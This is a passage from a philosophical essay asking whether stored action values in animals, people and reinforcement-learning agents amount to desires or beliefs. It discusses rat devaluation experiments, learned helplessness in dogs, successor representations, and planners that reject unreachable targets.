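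Aronowitz (2025) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that an agent's values lie partly in how it divides up the possibilities. In her example, Masha grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer sees any significance in keeping meat and dairy apart, and eating them together causes her no discomfort. But when she plans lunch, she still asks "meat or dairy?", and she would end up with a different meal if she asked "spicy or not?" The usual view is that Masha has secular values and an outdated way of sorting food. Aronowitz thinks instead that Masha is ambivalent, and that she could resolve this either by sorting food differently or by reconsidering what she cares about.

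The usual view is strongest for an agent whose designer fixed the rewards first and then chose the way of dividing the world that served them best. A hedge-trimming robot has to represent how tall the hedges are, while a robot that navigates a hedge maze needs only a floor plan. Their ways of dividing the world merely reflect their rewards. Human divisions have other sources. When French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, the French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which fits a difference between French and German verbs. Aronowitz infers that people's divisions carry information that their current rewards don't.

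That experiment shows that language affects how people divide events, but it doesn't show that the divisions contain values. Aronowitz acknowledges that she knows of no study that has looked for a person's former values in the way they now sort things. Masha's question might also be just a habit, like the man's habit of leaving the refrigerator open. One test would be whether she minds giving it up. If she drops it without regret as soon as a friend points it out, it probably didn't reflect anything she still valued.

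Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, also deny that an agent first describes the world and then evaluates it. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different objects together as cups because they all serve our purpose of drinking. In their theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over such experiences. Distributions ranked equally belong to the same "telic" state, from the Greek for "end". If you only want to get to the park, all routes there count as the same. If you also want coffee on the way, routes that pass your favourite café count as different from those that don't.

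On this theory, a new goal can change which states Rosa has, not only their values. While all she wants is something sweet, the doughnut and the strawberries are equivalent. When she also wants to eat lightly, they become different states, and the action value of "having something sweet" no longer helps her choose. Masha fits the theory less well, because she still divides states in a way that served a goal she no longer has. Amir and colleagues could say that some part of her still has the old goal, which is close to what Aronowitz thinks.

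The two theories make it harder to read an agent's desires from a table of values, because part of what the agent cares about may have helped determine which rows the table has. But neither theory completely removes the difference between description and evaluation. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, which it uses to predict what it will observe if it takes a given action. Rosa's goals determine whether she groups the doughnut with the strawberries, but they don't change how many calories it contains.

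## Rats and spoiled food: stored action values against present desires

Rosa wanted the doughnut less as soon as she read the label, before taking a bite. Psychologists have used similar changes in desire to find out why a rat presses a lever. A rat that has learned to press for food may press because it wants the food and believes that pressing will bring it. Or food may have followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement, whether or not the rat wants the food. The two kinds of rat behave alike until the food becomes less desirable.

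Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and what it thinks only if we know what it wants. Someone who only watches Harold walk to the locked library can't get round this problem, but an experimenter can, by changing what a rat wants without changing its beliefs, or the reverse.

### A desire test and a belief test

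In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this idea into two tests. They argued that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if the action passes both. If the animal acts because it wants an outcome, it should act less when the outcome loses its value (the desire test). If it acts because it believes that the action causes the outcome, it should act less when the action stops causing it (the belief test). They called their subject the "intentionality" of animal action, which is the philosophical term for the way mental states are about things. A rat that passes both tests has states about food and levers, which isn't the same as having an intention.

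The standard is strict because people are tempted to explain even a sunflower's turning towards the light by belief and desire. In reply to two critics, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) argued in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that such explanations won't be credible until someone specifies when we should reject them. They accepted that a single failed test proves little. For example, when a rat that has worked for sugar water while hungry is made thirsty instead, its behaviour changes only if it has previously had sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this and saw no change would wrongly conclude that the rat's behaviour had nothing to do with desire.

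### Going off the food

The desire test has to change how much a rat wants the food without giving it any new experience of what pressing does. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then taught the experimental group an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they gave all the rats access to the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything.

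The rats were tested without rewards, in what psychologists call an extinction test, because if pressing had still delivered the repulsive food, they could have learned afresh that pressing had unpleasant results. The rats that disliked the lever food pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food. A general effect of the treatment can't explain the difference, because every rat had acquired an aversion to one of the foods, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice, once giving the two foods on separate days and once alternating them within each session, and got the same result. The rats seem to have remembered which food pressing the lever had produced.

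Adams had found the opposite a year earlier. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, recounts that Adams trained rats for five days to press for sugar pellets and then gave them an aversion to the pellets. In the extinction test, they pressed as much as rats without the aversion. They already disliked the pellets by then, but they pressed less only once pressing produced pellets again.

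In 1982, Adams showed that the amount of training can determine whether rats press a lever less after developing an aversion to the food it earned them. Some of his rats earned 100 rewards by pressing and others earned 500. He then gave some rats in each group an aversion to the food by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and tested them all in extinction. The aversion reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100 rewards, but not in those that had earned 500. According to the review *Investigating habits*, rats in this kind of experiment encounter the food in its newly unpleasant state before they return to the lever, so the overtrained rats had the opportunity to learn that they no longer liked it.

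Dickinson later argued that the amount of training matters only indirectly. A well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences how the amount of food changes with the rate of pressing. If the food hardly depends on that rate, a habit can form after little training. This may explain Adams's earlier result, since in four of the five sessions food became available only about once a minute, however fast the rats pressed.

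### Juice that comes anyway

In the belief test, experimenters usually break the link between action and outcome by giving the outcome away for free. *Controlling one's world* describes such an experiment with marmosets, which each learned two actions that earned two different juices. The tests ran in four-day blocks. On the first two days, the monkeys worked for each juice in separate sessions as usual. On the last two days, they also got free juice. In one session, it was the same juice they were working for, so they could get it without doing anything. In another session, the free juice was the other kind, so they still had to act to get the juice they were working for. The monkeys responded less when the free juice was the same. Both sessions included free juice, so distraction or a full stomach can't easily explain the difference.

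Psychologists measure the link between an action and an outcome by a difference between two probabilities. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard formula:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose that juice is worth 10 to a marmoset, that acting brings it with a probability of 0.3, and that waiting never does. Acting then has a value of 3, waiting has a value of 0, and ΔP is 0.3. If free juice then starts to arrive with a probability of 0.3 whenever the monkey waits, ΔP falls to 0. Acting still has a value of 3, but waiting now does too, so the monkey no longer has a reason to act rather than wait.

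In this simple case, the difference in value between acting and waiting is always ΔP times the value of the juice. The belief test reduces ΔP and the desire test reduces the value of the juice, and either is enough to remove the difference. An experimenter who could read only the stored value of acting would miss the effect of the free juice because, as with Ivan, what matters is how much better an action is than the alternative.

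Unlike the desire test, the belief test can be passed by a model-free learner. The monkeys go on receiving juice while the experimenter changes the rules, so such a learner would pass once the stored value of waiting had risen from 0 to 3. Passing therefore doesn't prove that an animal has a belief about causes. Failing doesn't rule out such a belief either, since the study that gives the formula found that the behaviour of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder didn't match their knowledge of what an action achieves.

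Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who criticized Heyes and Dickinson, discussed chicks whose food receded when they approached it. The chicks still got the food on about 30 per cent of occasions, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson responded by citing a pigeon that, like the Williamses' birds, lost its food by pecking at a light. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the light again, and then it resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, the meals it got by not pecking should have weakened that belief, but they led it to start pecking again.

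### Why a stored value keeps the rat pressing

In *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) attribute the difference between the two kinds of rat to model-free versus model-based choice. Suppose a rat can press a lever or groom itself, and grooming is worth 1. Four presses in five drop a pellet into a tray, and the rat then goes to the tray and eats it, for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2, so the rat presses.

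The pellets then make the rat ill, and their reward falls from 10 to 0. The reward would probably become negative, but 0 keeps the arithmetic simple. A model-free rat still has a value of 7.2 for pressing, because it fell ill away from the lever and only pressing can produce the prediction errors that would correct this value. In the extinction test, it presses as eagerly as before. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value drops below 1 after 19 unrewarded presses, but the same happens in a rat that still likes the pellets. Experimenters therefore compare rats that still like the pellets with rats that don't, instead of waiting for a rat to stop.

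A model-based rat calculates the value of pressing from scratch. It predicts the pellet, gives it a reward of 0 and gets a value of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0 = 0, so it grooms itself instead. It would adjust just as quickly to a blocked route, as the robot did to the news about the lock. But Daw and colleagues note that the number of possible paths soon becomes too large to search.

There is a compromise, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993 under the name "successor representation". An agent that uses it stores a prediction of which states will follow each action, and keeps the rewards separate:

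Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) × r(x)

The sum runs over all states x. M(s, a, x) is the number of times the agent expects to arrive in x after taking action a in state s, with later arrivals discounted, and r(x) is the reward for arriving in x. The agent learns M by the same kind of error correction that a model-free agent uses to learn values, but it counts arrivals instead of rewards.

For the rat, pressing has an M of 0.8 for reaching a full tray, which brings no reward in itself, and an M of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for eating. The value of pressing is

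0.8 × 0 + 0.72 × 10 = 7.2

When the pellets lose their appeal, their reward drops from 10 to 0, and pressing is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.72 × 0 = 0. The rat passes the desire test without searching through future steps.

The 0.72 serves as the belief and the 10 as the desire. M is an imperfect match for a belief, because it also includes the discount and the rat's own later behavior. If the rat visited the tray after only half of its presses, its M for eating would be 0.36, even though the lever worked just as well.

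M can also be out of date. Suppose the pellets are still good, but the experimenter puts the rat beside the tray and lets it discover that the flap no longer opens. The rat lowers its prediction of eating from the tray. Its prediction of eating after a press stays at 0.72, because it learned that number by pressing and hasn't pressed since. All three kinds of rat valued pressing at 7.2 at the start, but their values now differ as follows.

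| How the rat chooses | After the pellets lose their appeal | After the flap stops opening |
|---|---|---|
| By stored action values | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| By a successor representation | 0 | 7.2 |
| By searching a model | 0 | 0 |

A rat with a successor representation thus acts on its present desires but sometimes on old beliefs.

### People and their habits

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Ida Momennejad and colleagues used the same pair of changes to find out which method people use. Participants learned that one starting point led through a middle stage to a large reward and that another led through a different middle stage to a small one. They then practised only the later part of each route. In one condition, the experimenters had swapped the rewards. In another, the rewards stayed in place, but each middle stage now led to the opposite end. Either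 change made the second starting point the better one. When asked which starting point they now preferred, participants adjusted more to the changed rewards than to the changed routes.

People who only stored action values would have adjusted to neither change, and people who searched a complete model would have adjusted equally to both. Participants adjusted less to the changed routes than to the other change, which points to a successor representation. But they did adjust somewhat to the changed routes, so they probably combined it with some search or with mental rehearsal of what they had just learned. The changed routes are also a better test of belief than free juice, since participants had no chance to relearn the value of the starting points by visiting them. Their worse performance on this test hardly suggests that they lack beliefs about what leads to what, because they had the information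 but didn't fully use it in choosing.

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to make people behave like Adams's overtrained rats. A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues with 31 people seemed to succeed. After eating their fill of a snack, people who had trained for three days kept pressing for it more than those who had trained for one day. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failures to produce habits by longer training, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment.

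In one of the five experiments, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their left or right wrist. Half practised each response twice and the others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. Responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist, and longer practice made no reliable difference. In a version with loud noises, up to 96 practice trials per warning did not make people less flexible either. In one of the snack experiments, people who trained for three days pressed over 11,000 times on average and those who trained for one day about 2,100 times, but both groups cut back equally on pressing for the snack they were full of.

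People may still have habits despite these failures. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may acquire habits but easily override them in a laboratory, where they are paying attention. They also cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average. In a field experiment, people behaved much like the rats with their spoiled food. Those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

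More recent attempts have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people who trained longer on a mobile phone game were less sensitive to a loss of value, though the most engaged players tended to stay flexible despite training more. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that reveals inflexible responses within about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one version and about 30 per cent in another.

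It is less clear that human habits consist of stored action values. If they did, people who rely more on model-free learning in other tasks should do worse on the desire test. According to de Wit and colleagues, several studies found no such relation, although people who rely more on model-based learning did better. The phone-game study even found that model-free learning was associated with flexible behaviour. So the stored value of 7.2 explains an overtrained rat's behaviour well, but in people a habit may be a direct link from a situation to a response, with no forecast of reward.

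### A craving for salt

The overtrained rat works for food it no longer wants. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) produced the opposite case in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. Whenever one lever slid out of the wall, their rats received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea into their mouths. When another lever slid out, they received sugar water. The rats didn't have to touch either lever, but they learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to back away from the salt lever.

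The experimenters then used drugs to give the rats a severe salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced before. When the salt lever next appeared, with no squirt of salt, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it as eagerly as the sugar lever. A rat guided by the lever's stored value would have backed away, because every earlier squirt of salt had tasted disgusting.

An earlier experiment suggests that this result did not depend on the levers. In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan describes how Berridge and Jay Schulkin gave rats salt water and sugar water, one flavoured bitter and the other sour. They then made the rats short of salt for the first time and offered them the two flavours in plain water. The rats preferred the flavour that had been paired with salt. They also showed signs of pleasure when they tasted it, although they had found the flavour unpleasant by itself.

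Berridge explains such results by "incentive salience", a motivational pull that makes an animal notice a reward or its cue and move towards it. He calls this "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from pleasure and from a considered desire for a goal. On his account, the strength of the pull depends on what the animal has learned about the cue and on the state of its body when it meets the cue. The rat needs only to remember that the lever means salt, and its body's shortage of salt determines how strongly it is drawn to the lever.

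In the successor representation, M, the rat's prediction that it will taste salt after the lever appears, is unchanged, but r(salt), the reward for tasting it, has changed from negative to positive. The rat can't have looked up the new r, because it had only ever recorded a negative one. It must have worked out the value of salt from the predicted taste and its present need. Dayan's model includes a hard-wired evaluator for this purpose, alongside the learned values.

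This is puzzling because other rats changed their behaviour only after drinking sugar water while thirsty. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found both patterns in a single sequence of actions. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, and in one session rewarded them with sugar water. Half the rats were injected with lithium chloride immediately after that session, and the other half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In an extinction test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action, which was closest to the sugar, less often than the others did, but performed the first action just as often.

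In another experiment, all the rats had the injection immediately, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again before the test. These rats performed fewer of the first action as well. They had learned nothing new about the lever or the chain, so the first action wasn't a habit like that of Adams's overtrained rats. It depended on how much the rats valued the sugar, but on a value that they updated only by tasting it. (Robert Rescorla found that rats pressed or pulled less without tasting the food again, which Balleine and colleagues attribute to how close those actions were to the food in his apparatus.)

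A model-based rat can therefore fail the desire test too, if its record of the food's value is out of date. A rat that pulls the chain and then leaves the lever alone has two evaluations of the same sugar water, so there may be no single answer to whether it wants the sugar water.

The salt-deprived rats pass the desire test more impressively than any others, because their behaviour followed a value they had never experienced. But nothing suggests they would pass the belief test. Nibbling the lever had never brought salt, so they can't have learned that it would, and their approach resembles the pigeon's pecking. In *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory*, rats given a drug that interferes with memory still responded to a change in the food's value but seemed less sensitive to whether pressing produced the food. The study suggests that these rats may likewise be responding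 to cues for food. So a response to a change in value doesn't show, on its own, that an animal acts on a desire together with a belief.

### Wanting food and intending to get it

The overtrained rat is the clearest evidence against reading a stored action value as a desire for the outcome. Its value for pressing is as high as ever, even though the rat would leave the pellet in the tray. The stored value seems to be a record of how much the rat used to get from pressing, and it can still make the rat press after the desire has gone. An action-based theorist could reply that the rat now wants to press, since it is disposed to, but that view also implies, implausibly, that Tan's hungry man wants to leave the refrigerator door open.

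If an agent calculates its action values when it needs them, those values do follow its desires. But the desire is only one factor in the calculation, since the belief test can remove the agent's reason to act without changing the desire. A marmoset that stops working when the juice is free wants the juice as much as before. As with Rosa and the jammed cabinet, the outcome value matches the desire better than the action value does. The salt experiment suggests that the outcome value can depend on the agent's present condition as well as on what it has stored.

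None of this shows whether a rat intends to press the lever. If Sinhababu is right that an intention consists of a suitable desire and belief, a rat that passes both tests comes close to having one. On Bratman's view, the rat would also have to be settled on pressing, which the tests don't measure. They measure whether the animal changes course when its reasons change, and an agent with a firm intention may be slow to do so. Suppose a woman intends to finish a marathon and at the twentieth mile no longer sees any appeal in finishing. If she keeps running because she decided to that morning, she fails the desire test just as the overtrained rat does. Counting lever presses in an extinction test can't distinguish resolve like hers from the rat's habit, because the count doesn't show whether the agent ever considered what to do and settled the question.

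## Helpless animals and planners with unreachable targets: mistaken beliefs about what actions can do

A marmoset that stops working for juice when the juice is free is right that working makes no difference. But agents can also be wrong about what their actions achieve. An animal may want something as much as ever but stop trying because it wrongly expects to fail, and a planning program may head for a place that doesn't exist. Both mistakes change the agent's action values but not the value of the outcome.

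### Dogs that stopped trying

The best-known case of giving up by mistake comes from an experiment with dogs. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, strapped dogs into a hammock with a panel on either side of the head and gave them 64 electric shocks, about 90 seconds apart. Eight dogs learned to end each shock by pressing a panel. The experimenters excluded two others that didn't learn. For another eight dogs, the panels did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for that trial. The two groups received the same amount of shock and differed only in whether they could end it. A third group of eight skipped this stage.

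The next day, each dog had ten trials in a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. The lights went out, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier within those ten seconds, or end it by jumping later. Dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks failed to escape on 2.6 of the ten trials on average, and dogs with no earlier shocks failed on 2.3. Dogs whose panels had done nothing failed on 7.3. Six of these eight dogs failed at least nine times, and a week later five of the six still failed on every trial.

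Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs had learned that a shock was equally likely to end whatever they did. In the terms of the belief test, they had learned that ΔP was 0, which was true in the hammock but false in the box. The dogs hadn't just got used to shocks, since the first group had received just as much shock and escaped normally. In earlier experiments by Bruce Overmier and Seligman, dogs with the same history also reacted normally to the first shocks in the box, and they still failed to escape when the shocks were stronger. Nor had the dogs learned some movement that got in the way of jumping, because the effect also appeared in dogs that a drug had paralysed during the first set of shocks.

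Some of the helpless dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then went back to sitting through the next one. Seligman and Maier suggested that what the dogs had learned earlier stopped them from connecting the jump with the relief.

In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they received inescapable shocks in the hammock. When they returned to the box, they escaped normally. Another nine dogs began with shocks in the box that jumping didn't end, and they later did badly, so the experience of escaping protected the first nine, not familiarity with the box. The protected dogs also pressed the useless panels in the hammock more often than dogs without that experience. They had learned that their actions could end shocks, and their mistake was the opposite of helplessness: they kept trying where nothing worked.

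### Control as the thing an animal learns

Nearly fifty years later, Maier and Seligman (2016), in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, reversed their original theory. They now think that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged shock, and that animals instead learn that they have control.

The evidence comes mostly from male rats that could or couldn't end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain that prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-releasing neurons in the brainstem, which inhibits escape. If turning the wheel ends the shock, circuits at the front of the brain detect this and quiet the neurons. Damage to the brainstem area prevents helplessness, while a drug that activates the same neurons produces it in rats that have had no shocks. The neurons also stay oversensitive for about as long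 as the passivity lasts, usually two or three days. The original theory didn't easily explain why a learned belief would wear off so quickly.

These findings make it harder to infer a belief from passivity. The drugged rats have had no experience that could teach them that trying is useless, yet they behave like rats that have. Their passivity may not depend on action values at all, just as the pigeon's pecking did not. But rats must still be sensitive to what their actions achieve, because identical shocks affect them differently depending on whether the wheel works. On the revised theory, animals that give up may have learned nothing, and the ones that keep trying have learned something about what their actions can do.

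The two theories also make different predictions about food. Maier and Seligman originally expected that an animal that got food regardless of what it did would later be slow to learn to work for food. The revised theory gives no reason to expect this, because it explains passivity as an effect of shock.

Neither theory includes the claim that helpless animals mind the shock less. Shocked rats do lose some of their preference for sugar water, but Baratta and colleagues report that this happens equally in rats that could end the shocks and rats that couldn't. So a rat can come to care less about sugar water without becoming helpless.

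### A strong aversion and no preference

Suppose a shock has a value of −10 for a dog, and the dog expects the full shock whether it jumps or sits still. Both actions then have a value of −10, so the difference between them is 0. If the shock had a value of −1,000, the difference would still be 0. However much the dog hates the shock, that gives it no reason to prefer one action to the other. If jumping also takes effort with a value of −1, then jumping has a total value of −11 and sitting still is the better choice.

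A shock that the dog cannot avoid lowers all the dog's action values by the same amount, whereas the sealed room did not affect the robot's action values. Someone could therefore tell from the dog's action values that it expected something bad, but not just from watching it sit there.

Value freedom, Rehn's entropy measure, is higher for the helpless dog than for a dog that knows jumping prevents the shock, though hardly anyone would call the helpless dog freer. Leaving effort aside, the helpless dog values its two actions equally, so its value freedom is one bit, the maximum for two options. The other dog values jumping at 0 and sitting still at −10, so its value freedom is less than 0.001 bits.

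Rehn foresees this problem. He notes that an agent choosing between two actions that lead to the same state is obviously not free, and that dividing an action into several with the same result raises the entropy. If the dog can press the left panel, press the right panel, bark or keep still, and each is worth −10, its value freedom rises to 2 bits although it can achieve no more than before. Rehn therefore requires the agent to see the outcomes as different. Two holiday destinations may promise equal pleasure and still offer a real choice, because the holidays would be very different. But the entropy formula doesn't include this condition.

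Liljeholm (2021), in *Agency and goal-directed choice*, describes a measure that does capture it. She objects that action values run together what an action brings about and how much the agent wants it. Her alternative, instrumental divergence, looks only at what the actions bring about. If T₁(o) and T₂(o) are the probabilities of outcome o after each of two actions, and T*(o) is the average of the two, then

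ID = ½ Σ T₁(o) log₂[T₁(o) / T*(o)] + ½ Σ T₂(o) log₂[T₂(o) / T*(o)]

where each sum runs over all the outcomes. If jumping and sitting still both lead to the shock, the divergence is 0. If jumping always prevents the shock and sitting still never does, the divergence is 1 bit. If jumping works half the time, it is about 0.31 bits.

Liljeholm describes a choice between two places to live. In one, the first action usually brings food and the second usually brings water. In the other, both actions bring the same mixture of food and water. All four actions may have the same value for someone who is equally hungry and thirsty. After a large meal, however, she will want water more than food, and only the first place has an action that usually brings it. Norton and Liljeholm had people choose between gambling rooms that differed in their average winnings and in their divergence, which is how much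 the available gambles differed in their outcomes. A model that treated divergence as a kind of reward predicted people's choices better than models based on money alone, so people seem to value this sort of control.

High divergence doesn't necessarily make an agent less helpless, though. If pressing the panel in the hammock turned on a lamp but didn't affect the shock, pressing and not pressing would have different outcomes and the divergence would be 1 bit, but the dog would be as helpless about the shock as before. Liljeholm deliberately leaves out how much the agent cares about each outcome, because its preferences may change. Her measure therefore describes how much an agent can change, while helplessness concerns a particular thing that the agent wants to change. For the dog, the relevant number is the ΔP of the shock's ending, which is 0 with or without the lamp.

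### Why one success may not be enough

A dog newly placed in the box has never jumped the barrier, so its expectations about jumping must depend on something from before it arrived. Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan proposed in 2009 that animals use experience elsewhere to form general beliefs about how much control a new environment is likely to offer. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, had represented helplessness as a prior belief about the entropy of actions' outcomes, that is, how unpredictable those outcomes tend to be.

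A simplified example with invented figures shows how such a belief could keep a dog from escaping. Two dogs both think that jumping has an even chance of ending the shock. The first expects an action to have consistent results, so it believes jumping either nearly always works or hardly ever does. We can represent this as if it had already seen 0.1 successes and 0.1 failures. The second expects results to vary, as if it had already seen ten successes and ten failures. Both dogs now jump once, and the shock ends. The first dog's estimate of the chance that jumping works rises to 1.1/1.2, or 92 per cent, and the second's to 11/21, or 52 per cent.

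Suppose relief is worth 10, the effort of jumping subtracts 1, and both dogs think sitting still has a 50% chance of bringing relief. Sitting still is then worth 5 to both. Jumping is now worth 8.2 to the first dog but only 4.2 to the second, so the first jumps again and the second sits down, as Seligman and Maier's dogs did after an occasional escape.

The second dog reasons soundly, but it wrongly expects results in the box to vary a lot. If they did, one success would be weak evidence. Huys and Dayan stress that sound inference can lead to harmful beliefs. They also recognise that reliable outcomes are not enough for control, because two actions that always lead to the same shock have perfectly reliable outcomes.

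The second dog would need six successful jumps in a row before jumping became worth more than sitting still, and it would not make them without being forced. It is like the cleaning robot that stopped driving to the locked room and so never found out that the room was no longer locked. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced helpless dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, and the dogs began to escape on their own. This result fits both this explanation and the revised theory, since a dog that is made to escape can also learn that it has control.

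An agent that believes its actions make no difference may also think less about what to do. Liljeholm points out that careful deliberation takes effort, which is wasted if all actions have the same effects. *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) links perceived control to planning in a model that makes testable predictions about how reaction times relate to helplessness. If helplessness does reduce planning, a helpless animal may miss an escape that it could have found by looking ahead.

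### Values that depend on a goal

We can't tell from an ordinary action value whether an agent has given up on an outcome or stopped caring about it. Some artificial agents separate the two with goal-conditioned action values, written Q(s, a, g), which give the value of taking action a in state s if the agent's goal is g. In a common version, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so the value depends only on how likely the agent is to reach the goal and how soon.

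The cleaning robot's action value was 4.5 both for driving to a room with 10 units of dust that was locked half the time and for driving to an open room with 5 units. If the goal is to have cleaned the room, the goal-conditioned value of driving is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first room and 0.9 for the second. Multiplying these by 10 and 5 still gives 4.5 in both cases, but with goal-conditioned values the robot stores the odds of reaching the goal separately from the worth of the dust. A wish would appear as a goal with a high worth for which every action has a value of 0.

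Like an ordinary action value, a goal-conditioned value is not a desire. The robot can have one for every goal it might pursue, including getting into a room with no dust, without wanting to reach any of them. The value is an efficacy belief that also reflects delay. The worth of the goal is again the better candidate for desire.

### Planners that invent their targets

Many planning programs choose their own intermediate goals. One part, the generator, proposes situations to aim for, and the program then works out which would lead to the most reward. The generator is usually a trained network, which can propose situations the agent has never been in. This helps the agent cope with new surroundings, but some of the proposed situations are impossible.

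In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) study this problem in a simple game. An agent moves around a grid with lava on some squares, looking for a sword and a shield. Once it has both, it can defeat a monster and collect a reward. The game ends if the agent steps in lava or meets the monster without both items. The agent cannot drop items.

A proposed target can be unreachable in two ways. Some targets could never occur in the game, such as a grid with no agent on it. Others are possible situations that the agent can no longer reach. For example, an agent that has picked up the sword can't return to any situation where it lacks the sword, although it could have reached many of them a few moves earlier. Whether a target of this second kind is reachable depends on the agent's current situation, as it did for the robot whose owner walled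 up a doorway.

Such targets cause errors because many planners estimate the value of being at a target and assume that they can reach it. Suppose that the cleaning robot's generator proposes a nonexistent door into the sealed room with 100 units of dust. The robot then values heading for the door at 90, as it would if the door were real, and drives into the wall. The correct value is 0. The robot is still right that the dust would be worth 100 if it could get in.

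Zhao and colleagues add a second network, the evaluator, which estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a target. After each step from state s to state s′, the evaluator revises its estimate for target g by the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

The distance from s′ is set to 0 if the agent has reached the target and to infinity if the game has ended before it got there. Suppose the evaluator initially estimates that every situation is 3 steps from a target that the agent can't reach. After one move, the estimate from the new position is still 3, so the estimate for the previous position rises towards 4. Further moves push the estimates towards 5, 6 and beyond, because the agent never reaches the target and so no distance is ever set to 0. In practice, the evaluator assigns a probability to each number of steps up to a limit. If the estimated probability of reaching the target within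 the time allowed is close to 0, the planner rejects the target and can then try another or explore at random.

The evaluator can only learn this if its training includes targets that the agent fails to reach, and a popular method called hindsight relabelling removes them. If an agent set out for the sword and ended up in a corner, the method records the episode as a successful trip to the corner. The agent can learn a lot from such episodes about how to reach places, but almost nothing about which places it can't reach. Zhao and colleagues therefore add examples that pair the agent's situation with two other kinds of target. Some are targets that the generator has proposed, including impossible ones. Others are situations from earlier games on the same map, so an agent that took the sword first may be given a target from a game in which it had only the shield.

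The evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and treat a reachable target as out of reach. Zhao and colleagues point out that the agent may then turn to a riskier target. Rejecting reachable targets is the planner's counterpart of learned helplessness. An evaluator that learned to reject everything would stop the planner from pursuing good targets as well as bad ones, so a good evaluator has to reduce both kinds of error.

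They tested the evaluator in eight sets of experiments, using three types of planner and two games, the sword game and one other, and averaged each reported result over 20 runs. One planner, Skipper, trained on 50 maps and was then tested on new ones, some with more lava and some with less. Its generator proposed impossible targets about 3 per cent of the time and possible situations that were out of reach about 5 per cent of the time. With the evaluator, Skipper estimated much more accurately which targets it could reach, for both reachable and unreachable targets. It also followed fewer hopeless plans and did better on the new maps. Another planner, LEAP, which plans a whole chain of targets in advance, improved in the same ways. LEAP had more room to improve because one bad target can ruin its entire chain.

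The third planner, Dyna, simulates what might follow an action and updates its stored action values as if this had happened. Simulating an impossible situation can therefore raise an action value and leave it too high long after the simulation ends. When the evaluator rejected such updates, Dyna's action values became more accurate and it played better. Anyone who read its original action values as desires would have been misled, because events that could never happen had distorted them.

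These are small artificial worlds, which Zhao and colleagues chose because they could calculate exactly which targets were reachable. The results are good evidence that the method corrects the errors it was designed to correct, but they don't show how well it would work where nobody can calculate the right answers. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the evaluator as a "firewall" and likens the planners' behaviour to delusions in psychiatry. The comparison is loose, since a deluded person keeps a belief despite evidence against it, while a planner without an evaluator doesn't check whether it can reach its target.

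### Assuming choices that one will not make

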